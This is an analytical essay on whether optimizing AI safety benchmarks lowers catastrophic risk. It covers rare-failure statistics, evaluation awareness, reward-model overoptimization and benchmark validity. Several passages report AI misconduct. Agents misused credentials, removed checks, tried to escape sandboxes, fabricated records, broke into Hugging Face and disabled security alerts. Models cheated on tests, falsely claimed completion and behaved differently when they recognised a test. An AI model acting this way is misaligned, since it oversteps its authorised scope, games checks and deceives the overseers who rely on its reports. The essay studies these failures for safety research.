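A hill-climber also has to find out which of two versions fails less often. If a change cuts the failure rate from 40% to 20%, a researcher needs about 80 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it cuts the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, that rises to about 47,000 trials of each. Few teams could run that many trials for each of 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing common failures. They used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 0.9 on it, to leave room for improvement, and this rule excludes most rare failures.

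Testers can do much better than this arithmetic suggests if they know which situations could cause a failure. Suppose a model can fail only in one kind of situation, which comes up once in 10,000 uses. If testers recreate that situation 300 times and the model never fails, its failure rate there is probably below 1%, so its rate across all uses is probably below one in a million. Reaching the same conclusion by testing ordinary uses would take about three million trials. Jailbreak tests and behavioral audits partly use this approach, putting models in situations that are unusually likely to elicit bad behavior. But the calculation assumes that testers know every kind of situation in which the model could fail, and that the model behaves the same way in the test as it would in the real situation.

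### Failures without a benchmark

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why a failure might not have a benchmark for agents to hill-climb on. The failure may be new, because only the most capable models show it. Or it may have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test, even though it could be dangerous in stronger ones.

They also expect some failures to appear only when an agent works on a task for days. Observing 300 two-day runs would take 600 days of agent time, and even if no run failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be 1%. Capability researchers get feedback sooner, so safety could fall behind capabilities even as safety scores rise.

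Audits can find failures that nobody had listed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for flaws in its models. The agents found models that used someone else's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and made up records without telling the user.

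Researchers can now build a benchmark for each of these failures, so the gap may only be temporary. The delay matters more if a failure does serious harm the first time it happens. These failures were mild enough for OpenAI to learn from them after they happened, but skeptics worry most about failures that would be catastrophic the first time.

### When a model recognizes a test

A bigger test doesn't help if the model recognizes it and behaves differently elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 risk report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that this could weaken behavioral tests as evidence of alignment (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A model might even deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities so that its developer would be more likely to release it or would monitor it less.

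Researchers can count how often models mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. A 2026 forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, puts the rate at 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioral audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's analysis, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned tests 0.8% of the time but showed internal signs of awareness 6.5% of the time. A drop in mentions therefore may not mean that models recognize tests less often.

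Later in 2026, Anthropic reported the share of audit transcripts in which internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. We can't compare the 43% with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, because the methods differ. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made these choices better or worse, or by how much.

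Several other experiments have tried to measure this effect. Apollo Research and OpenAI removed or inserted remarks about tests in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, then counted covert actions, meaning misconduct that the model hides. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task to tell two Claude models that they were in a benchmark. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, whose study Infobae describes, compared how often six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases from OpenAI's coding tool. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on harmful requests with different introductions.

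| Models | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Remarks about tests removed | Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% |
| o3 | Remarks about tests inserted | Covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Told it was in a benchmark | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Told it was in a benchmark | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| Six models | Test instead of real use | Heeded warnings less often, by 10.2 to 37.4 points |
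| 35 open models | Told that a grader would assess the reply | Compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% |
| 35 open models | Told that the situation was real | Compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 12.2% |

The results for o3 and Fable 5.2 are what skeptics fear. If awareness improved every model's behavior equally, it wouldn't matter much for hill-climbing, because the better version would still get the better score. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 in both conditions, so someone choosing between them would have picked the right one. But its lead was 23 points without the extra sentence and 46 points with it, so a developer who relied on an obvious test would have thought the improvement was twice as large as it was.

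This comparison comes from a single environment, built as a trap, and peralice calls the work tentative. Across a larger set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and the next-best model about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with a weak grader, though peralice had thought Anthropic might have solved the simpler kinds of reward hacking.

Hsu and Arnesen's six models behaved worse in the test than in real use. Their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones. How they interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. When a model correctly identified the test as one of heeding warnings, it heeded the warning 61.3% of the time. When it mistook the test for one of resisting malicious instructions, it did so only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for such an instruction.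 The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

Nayan and colleagues describe benchmark results as an optimistic upper bound on how safely a model will behave in use, but their own experiment gives this only mixed support. Mentioning a grader made the models more careful, but telling them that the situation was real had a slightly larger effect in the same direction. The team also found little relationship between different measures of awareness, with only one of 15 correlations statistically significant. Even the direction of the error varies, so we can't correct a safety score by subtracting some amount for evaluation awareness.

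Developers have also tried to suppress test awareness inside the model. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. A natural interpretation is that Sonnet had been behaving well because it recognized the tests.

That conclusion may be premature. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B, an open model, that behave differently when the model mentions being tested. When they held these neurons at their normal values, the model almost stopped mentioning tests and also refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell in responses that didn't mention a test, and the loss of these remarks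 accounted for only 4–10% of the decrease. About half came from changes to a part of the same neurons' output that directly pushes the model toward refusing. A developer who suppresses a model's awareness of tests in this way may therefore also be disabling some of its safety training.

Steering a model's activations too strongly can also break the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-32B returned empty responses under some settings. The o3 experiment avoided both problems because it changed only the text of the model's reasoning, so it is better evidence that awareness can improve behavior in tests.

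Models may also become more aware of tests even if no one optimizes a safety score. Feng and colleagues compared OLMo 3, another open model, after each of three training stages. Its outputs mentioned tests about equally often after the first two stages, but much more often after the third, which used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Companies use this kind of training to make models more capable, so a test that works on one model may fail on its successor.

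### Did any score warn of the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Kumari writes that the models had become focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it. UK AISI, the government institute where Bowkis and colleagues work, disclosed that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic also reported incidents with its own models.

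Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, but we can't judge from one case how well alignment ratings predict incidents. To find out, researchers would have to compare the ratings of models that caused incidents with those of models that had similar access to real systems but caused none.

The agents in these incidents misbehaved during tests, which doesn't fit the simplest worry about evaluation awareness. One possible reason, suggested by Hsu and Arnesen's results, is that an agent that thinks it is in a hacking exercise treats everything it can reach, including real companies, as part of the exercise. If so, recognizing the test would make the agent more dangerous. This is only a guess, and the incidents may have had different causes.

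In another case, tests did lead a developer to act. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Testing was useful enough to change an expensive decision, although staying within scope is only one aspect of safety and we can't know what the model would have done after release.

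A safety test can be useful in this way because testers can often learn more from a bad result than from a good one. If a model exceeds its scope in 5 of 100 runs, testers can be fairly confident that the true rate under those conditions is above 1.5%. If it never exceeds its scope in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. So a test can give a developer good reason to hold a model back even if it could never show that the model is safe.

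A bad result can also be a false alarm, as it might have been for some of Hsu and Arnesen's models. But a missed warning could do far more harm than a false alarm, which usually wastes a developer's time and money. Even a test that nobody hill-climbs on can lower the risk if developers are willing to act on its results.

### Do mild and severe failures share causes?

Failures matter in proportion to how often they happen and how much harm they do. If failure i has probability pᵢ in each use and does hᵢ units of harm, then

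expected harm per use = Σ pᵢhᵢ

In an invented example, a chatbot flatters the user in 20% of conversations, doing one unit of harm each time, and once in a million conversations does something ten million times as bad. Flattery contributes 0.2 units to the expected harm per conversation, and the rare failure contributes 10. If a new training method halves only the flattery, the total falls from 10.2 to 10.1, or by about 1%. If it halves both, the total falls to 5.1. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the two failures have a common cause.

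There is some reason to think better scores often lower the risk of a catastrophe. When OpenAI's auditors caught models using other people's credentials or removing checks, the models were trying to finish their assigned tasks. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to solve a test. Both cases look like ordinary reward hacking with more at stake, and researchers already have benchmarks for reward hacking. Training that teaches a model to respect limits in a coding exercise might also make it respect the limits of a real network.

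However, similar conduct can have different causes. Infobae also describes an OpenAI agent that turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent overstepped because it interpreted the instruction too broadly, as covering the alerts too. Training the agent to obey more strictly would improve a score that counted only disobedience, but it could make this mistake more common.

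Researchers could test for common causes directly. They could take a capable agent that sometimes exceeds its scope, reduce its reward hacking with one of the methods Chen and colleagues' agents found, and check whether it also stays within its scope more often in realistic simulations. If it did, the case for improving scores on mild failures would be much stronger. Otherwise, researchers would know they need a separate measure for scope.

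This reply is weakest for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues an objective of its own. A scheming model has a motive to do well on every mild test, so lower rates of flattery or cheating would be little evidence of whether a model is scheming. Greenblatt expected current testbeds to be least useful for this problem.

### Research that no score can grade

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from UK AISI's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a bad drug may kill them. A petri dish experiment is safe, but its results may not hold in people.

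Developers who want an AI system to make money can train it in stages. They can reward it for its profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and then for the value of a whole company. The risk grows at each stage, but they can learn from limited losses. In alignment, nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, watch what happens and then adjust its training. The note suggests that there may be no feedback on alignment that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

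The incidents of 2026 gave direct evidence because agents actually acted without permission, and developers survived to learn from them. This is an undesirable way to collect evidence, but if models improve gradually and each generation's failures resemble the last one's, survivable incidents will keep providing some warning. If models improve in sudden jumps, a catastrophe could be the first sign of a new kind of failure.

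Once researchers have collected their indirect evidence, someone has to combine it into an overall estimate of the risk that the next system is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every study behind it is correct, because the studies may share a hidden weakness.

Suppose researchers start with an even chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or roughly 5%, about 50 times as high. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it. Benchmark scores that rise together can mislead in the same way if the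 benchmarks depend on the same assumption.

Scientists in other fields eventually correct mistakes like this. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get a second chance if an overly optimistic estimate leads a company to release a misaligned system.

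Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check a score. In normal science, they have to interpret experiments, but they can run more to test an interpretation. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or planning how to build a superintelligence safely, they can only think and argue. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science and a weak one with conceptual research.

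Carlsmith considers much alignment research to be normal science, and thinks AI systems could eventually do it as well as top human experts. Researchers could then use these systems to get better at evaluating conceptual work. The systems could run many experiments on ways to supervise AI, and on how models behave when they move from tasks people can grade to tasks people can't. They could also study models' internal activations for signs of deception. He warns that scheming models could distort some of this evidence.

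On this view, hill-climbing on known failures can help even if those failures would never directly cause a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. An AI research assistant that behaves this way will produce false results about safety too. Both behaviors are fairly easy to measure, and reducing them lets researchers rely more on the experiments their AI assistants run.

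Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the errors that remain after training. If an assistant makes 100 errors in its research and reviewers can spot 90 of them, training it on the reviewers' judgments might remove those 90 and leave the other 10. The research would be much better, but reviewers would no longer find anything wrong with it and might trust it too much. Some of the remaining errors may also be unlike any that people make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

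Much of this disagreement is about whether good work on problems that people can grade predicts good work on problems they can't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to study this. Researchers could have non-experts use AI to attempt a task that only experts can grade, then have experts check the results. They could also have agents continue research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ended, then compare the agents' conclusions with those people reached. Researchers could score and hill-climb on both tasks, and a method that failed them would be a poor choice for harder research. If a method passed, researchers would still have to judge whether it would work on problems that no expert has solved.

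## When is a safety metric good enough to optimize?

Researchers can't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so they have to decide how good a proxy must be before they optimize it. That depends on how closely the proxy tracks that risk and how many methods they plan to try.

### What a correlation is worth

Suppose a team has many candidate training methods. Each has a proxy score, such as its accuracy on a benchmark, and a true effect on the target that nobody sees. Measure both in standard deviations from the average method, and assume they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

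target = ρ × proxy + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where the noise is a standard normal variable unrelated to the proxy. If the team tries n methods and keeps the one with the best proxy score, the noise averages out to zero, and

expected gain on the target = ρ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables.

| Methods tried (n) | m(n) | Gain if ρ = 0.5 | Gain if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
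| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 1.32 | 0.26 |
| 1,600 | 3.37 | 1.69 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.39 |

In the August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a team of agents typically scored about 150 methods. With ρ = 0.5, the top scorer of 150 would be about 1.32 standard deviations better than average on the target. With ρ = 0.1, it would be only 0.26 better, slightly less than a team could expect from comparing two methods on the better proxy. More searching can't make up the difference, because the weaker proxy would need more than 10³⁸ methods to produce the same gain.

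These are averages, and a single winner can fall short of them. With ρ = 0.5 and 150 methods, the winner has about a 7% chance of being worse than the average method on the target. With ρ = 0.1, the chance is about 40%.

In this model, any metric that correlates positively with the target gives a positive expected gain, so the view shared by Marks and Ngo that bad metrics are worse than none isn't quite true here. A weak metric can still do harm by taking effort from other work or by misleading people about their progress. With ρ = 0.1, for example, the winner scores 2.65 standard deviations above average on the metric, ten times its expected improvement on the target.

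### What noise costs

Suppose 150 methods each have a true accuracy of 50%, and the team scores each one on a fresh sample of 200 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The best of the 150 scores will be about 2.65 standard errors too high, so the winner will appear about 9 points better than it is.

When the methods really do differ, noise also leads the team to pick the wrong ones. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of s and each score has a standard error of e, the correlation between the measured score and the target shrinks to

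ρ × s / √(s² + e²)

The next table assumes that s is 5 points and that a perfectly measured score would have a correlation of 0.5 with the target.

| Questions per method | Apparent lead of the best of 150 equal methods | Correlation after noise | Expected gain from the best of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26 points | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 9 points | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| 800 | 5 points | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 0.50 | 1.3 |

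Going from 25 questions to 200 nearly doubles the gain, but an unlimited number would add only about a fifth more. To improve further, the team has to find a better proxy. Retesting the winning method on new questions gives an unbiased estimate of its score, but it doesn't recover a better method the team has already passed over.

Teams usually score every method on the same questions. This makes comparisons less noisy, because an unusually hard set lowers every score, but it also lets methods gradually fit those questions.

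### When more selection makes things worse

So far, trying more methods has always helped at least a little, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that with real proxies, further optimization can make results worse. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used one large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimized a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, an effect they call overoptimization.

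The simplest method they tried was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which describes how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally produce:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. If a proxy's peak came at n = 150, for example, the formula would put the end of the gain at roughly n = 25 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell away more slowly.

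With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If a proxy is the target plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

expected target = average target + (proxy − average proxy) × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(noise))

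With ρ = 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of the target, so a method that looks 20 points better than average is actually about 5 points better. A higher proxy score still means a higher expected target, so Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that optimization produced answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length well after it stopped helping.

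*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found the same problem in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in chatbot training. In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The target is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when the cars drive normally. But when the researchers trained the cars only to raise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than before training. A correlation measured on ordinary behavior is therefore weak evidence about optimized behavior.

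Optimizing a proxy can also keep improving the target as the correlation between them fades. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proved that if the target and the error are jointly normal and the target varies more, selecting harder on the proxy keeps raising the target, even though the correlation between proxy and target approaches zero among the selected cases. For instance, if the correlation is 0.5 across all methods, it is about 0.23 among the top tenth by proxy score and 0.18 among the top hundredth. A score can therefore help separate good methods from poor ones and still be nearly useless for ranking the leaders.

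### Rare errors that win

Extreme errors are the greater danger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared light-tailed errors, which are very rarely extreme, with heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme much more often. They assumed that the proxy is the target plus an independent error and that only results with a proxy score above a high threshold are accepted. If the errors are light-tailed and the target has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the target without limit. If the error has a much heavier tail than the target, the gain eventually disappears, because almost everything above a very high threshold got there through a huge error. The result can be even worse when the target and the error are related, and Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which the target falls to its lowest possible value.

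A benchmark accuracy can't exceed 100%, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But a trick that takes a method to the top of the leaderboard has much the same effect. Suppose ρ is 0.5 for ordinary methods, but one method in 1,000 uses a trick that adds ten standard deviations to its proxy score and has no effect on the target. If any of a team's n methods use the trick, one of those will have the highest proxy score.

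| Methods tried | Chance that the trick wins | Expected gain without the trick | Expected gain with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 150 | 14% | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| 1,600 | 80% | 1.69 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.93 | 0.00 |

The expected gain peaks at around 150 methods and then falls almost to zero. A team that first checked the metric on 50 methods would have a 95% chance of not seeing the trick, and in that case would reasonably conclude that the metric was sound.

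Kwa and colleagues checked whether the scores from two openly available reward models were heavy-tailed. The scores mostly appeared light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. Because random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, they also searched for inputs that one of the models scored unusually high, but the highest rewards they found were modest. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the researchers note that errors in future reward models could still be heavy-tailed.

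### What to check before climbing

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper on the August experiment, gives its team's rules for accepting a benchmark.

| Rule | Problem it guards against |
|---|---|
| The untrained model scores below 0.9 | Too little room for improvement |
| The untrained model scores above 0.05 | The model may be failing because it lacks an ability |
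| At least 25 independently graded samples | Scores that are mostly noise |
| Labels are correct in about 25 inspected examples | Rewarding wrong answers |
| About 25 inspected responses show the intended behavior | Mistaking confusion about the task for misbehavior |
| The topic, data source, scorer or format differs from the other benchmarks' | Measuring the same thing several times |
| Scoring takes about 30 minutes or less | Feedback too slow for climbing |

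The limit of 0.9 makes sense because noise matters more when a model has less room to improve. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 7% of the headroom for a model that starts at 50%. For a model that starts at 90%, it is about 21%, so a few lucky answers could look like a large improvement.

Twenty-five samples is a low minimum for choosing among 150 methods, though the team's benchmarks averaged around 200. If a benchmark generates thousands of questions by filling in templates, the rule sensibly counts only the underlying scenarios, since a model that handles one version will probably handle the others.

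Inspecting 25 examples will usually catch careless labeling but often miss occasional mistakes. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sample has a 93% chance of including at least one error, compared with 40% if 2% are wrong. Inspection takes little effort, so a team that plans to run hundreds of trials could check a few hundred examples.

Reading the responses helps establish construct validity, which means that a test measures the quality it is named for. Psychologists usually look for evidence that the test agrees with other tests of the same quality and agrees less with tests of different qualities. Many safety benchmarks fail on both counts, as Desai and colleagues' comparison showed for tests of ethics and bias.

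Researchers can check whether a metric is good enough before they optimize it, but they first have to define precisely what they want to measure. "Honesty" is too vague, for example, because a model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies on request. Researchers should also compare different methods on the same model, rather than compare different models.

None of the admission rules requires evidence that a benchmark agrees with an independent measure. The team checked for such agreement only after hill-climbing, using Petri to audit four methods for deception and four for prompt injection. The audits rated conduct from 1 (safe) to 10.

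| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Broadly the same methods did poorly on the benchmarks and in the audits. But the lowest-ranked deception method had a positive benchmark score even though it did significantly worse than the untrained model in the audit, so a slight gain on the benchmarks was no evidence that a method had made the model safer.

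Four methods are too few to estimate a correlation. Even with 30, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. Before optimizing the metric, a team could run a pilot with 50 or 100 deliberately varied methods, including some it expects to fail, and audit them all. This would take a lot of work, but less than spending months on a metric with a correlation of 0.1.

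The audit is itself a proxy, so a benchmark that correlates with it may not correlate with conduct in real use. If the benchmark has a correlation of 0.5 with the audit, and the audit has a correlation of 0.5 with conduct in real use, the correlation between the benchmark and real use could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. If both correlations were 0.9, it would be at least 0.62. Moderate agreement with an audit may therefore be enough reason to optimize a benchmark if the goal is a better audit result, but it is weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

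Before optimizing a metric, researchers should use it to score methods they know are worthless, such as a model that refuses everything, gives the same answer every time or produces gibberish. If any of these scores well, the metric needs an additional check. For its larger models, Chen's team treated a response as gibberish if it had fewer than three words, or if fewer than 40% of its words were distinct. A rule like this doesn't use an AI judge, so an agent can't pass it by persuading a judge.

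People won't think of every trick, as Wen and colleagues found with weak-to-strong supervision. A team could first reward agents for getting a high score by any means, using a copy of the test that it then discards. This search would be more likely than a pilot of ordinary methods to find a one-in-1,000 trick. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme rewards instead of relying on random samples.

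Tests for side effects also need more questions than the 200 or 300 that the August experiment used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45%, a team would need nearly 1,600 questions for each version of the model, assuming the two versions answered separate sets. The team could save money by using a short test while optimizing and a long one on the final candidates.

**A different kind of held-out test.** The August paper distinguishes held-out tests by whether they change the scenario, the subject or the format. A new format is usually the hardest to pass by accident, particularly if the grader is also different. One such test isn't enough. In the jailbreak runs that optimized a single benchmark, each winner improved on one score that its run hadn't optimized and got worse on two others.

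### How the bar rises with the number of trials

A metric good enough for a team comparing two methods may not be good enough for thousands of automated trials. The next table shows how many questions a team needs so that luck adds only 2 percentage points to the top score, when all its methods have a true accuracy of 50%. It also shows how rare a winning trick must be for the team to have a 95% chance of never encountering it.

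| Methods tried | Questions needed | Highest acceptable rate of winning tricks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 1 in 40 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 1 in 200 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 1,600 | 7,100 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,300 | 1 in 195,000 |

Going from 150 methods to 10,000 only about doubles the number of questions needed, but tricks have to be 67 times as rare. Noise is therefore a manageable problem for automated research, and tricks are the main reason to demand more of the metric. The table also understates the risk of tricks with AI agents, because it assumes every method has the same small chance of using one. Agents that share a leaderboard can copy a trick as soon as one of them finds it.

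No pilot could show by sampling alone that winning tricks are rarer than 1 in 31,000. A team running thousands of trials has to limit how hard it optimizes the metric or check the winners independently of it.

Some recent theory supports limiting how far an imperfect metric is optimized. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a highly capable AI pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong objective will cause a catastrophe, while one with suitably limited capabilities produces good results. The theorem is about AI systems acting in the world, so it applies only loosely to a search through training methods. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalizing a system for moving too far from its original behavior can guarantee an improvement on the true goal, and that the penalty can be smaller if the proxy correlates more strongly with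 that goal.

The safe amount of optimization also depends on how much evidence went into the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed during optimization. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimization stops helping and may do harm. For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so the number of answers worth trying should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons raises the achievable gain very slowly, since doubling it means raising M to the fourth power, for example from 100 comparisons to 100 million. The formula fitted their data well, but they studied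 reward models, and nobody has shown that it also holds for safety benchmarks.

Checking the winners separately is probably the better option for most teams, and it can take surprisingly little effort. Suppose a team uses a proxy with ρ = 0.5 to narrow 150 methods to ten, then audits those ten and keeps the best. If the audit measured the target perfectly, the expected gain would be about 2.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 from the proxy alone. A real audit would give less, but it would still catch many of the tricks that raise proxy scores without improving the target. Chen and colleagues similarly used held-out benchmarks to choose among their leading methods. With a shortlist, the proxy only has to get some good methods into the top ten, which is much easier than identifying the best one.

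A team can also replace the metric during the climb. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of retraining the proxy at regular intervals on answers from the partly optimized model. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, dividing the climb into k stages adds βd log k to the final gold score. The improvement comes from correcting the proxy on the unfamiliar answers that optimization produces, and retraining doesn't reduce ordinary noise. The equivalent for a safety benchmark would be to check every few dozen trials how the leading methods behave and write new questions about whatever looks wrong.

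## How can researchers tell that a safety metric has saturated?

Researchers can repair a metric during a climb, but at some point they may need to stop using it. A metric has saturated when a higher score no longer tells them anything about the target. People also call a metric saturated when they notice any of these:

- The best scores are close to the maximum.
- The leading methods differ by less than the noise.
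- Most of the remaining errors are faults in the test.
- The score keeps rising, but independent measures of the same behavior don't improve.

Each of these problems needs a different response. Adding questions reduces noise, for example, but doesn't correct a wrong answer key. Only a comparison with independent measures directly tests whether a metric tracks the safety property it is meant to measure, and a metric can fail that comparison long before its score nears the maximum.

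### Scores near the maximum

The MASK honesty benchmark looks nearly saturated for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, which had dishonesty rates below 2% under xAI's revised grading rule. The grading may be too inaccurate to tell the two models apart. MASK's original automated grader disagreed with the benchmark designers' labels on about one example in seven. A grader must be much more accurate than that on honest replies to distinguish a lie rate of 1% from one of 2%.

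A near-perfect score on a valid benchmark may mean that models have mastered the task. On a safety test, they have mastered only the situations it covers. They may still fail in rare cases or behave differently when they don't think they are being tested.

An easy test can also remain useful for detecting when a model gets worse. When Chen and colleagues had agents train a 72-billion-parameter model to be safer, they checked every version on grade-school math problems, which nobody would hill-climb on to improve a leading model. Of the 90 versions they rejected, 24 had become significantly worse at math.

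### Gaps smaller than the noise

Suppose an old model gives honest answers to 96% of 200 questions and a new one to 97%. If each model answered its own random sample of n questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

If the old model scores 96% and the new one scores 97% on a 200-question test, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points. The new model could be anywhere from 2.6 points worse to 4.6 points better. A developer could still report that the new model closed a quarter of the remaining headroom, since it gained one of the four points available, although that gain amounts to two answers.

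| Questions per model | Margin on the difference | Chance of detecting a true gain from 96% to 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±3.6 points | 8% |
| 1,000 | ±1.6 points | 23% |
| 2,600 | ±1.0 point | 50% |
| 5,300 | ±0.7 points | 80% |

Shrinking the margin of error to one point takes about 2,600 questions per model, and even then a team would miss a true one-point gain half the time.

Teams can do better by giving both models the same questions and comparing them only where they disagree. The old model failed eight of the 200. If the new model passes two of those and fails no new ones, that is weak evidence of improvement, because if two equally good models disagreed on two questions, the new one would do better on both a quarter of the time. For the difference to be significant on the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the new model would have to pass at least six of the eight and fail no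 new ones. So if the old model fails five or fewer questions, even a perfect score from its successor wouldn't be a significant improvement, however many questions the benchmark has.

Even when researchers run the same test many times, the result still depends on which questions happen to be in it. Anthropic, for example, averages some of its coding results over 25 trials, but this only addresses the randomness in the model's answers, most of which it removes.

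### How common is saturation?

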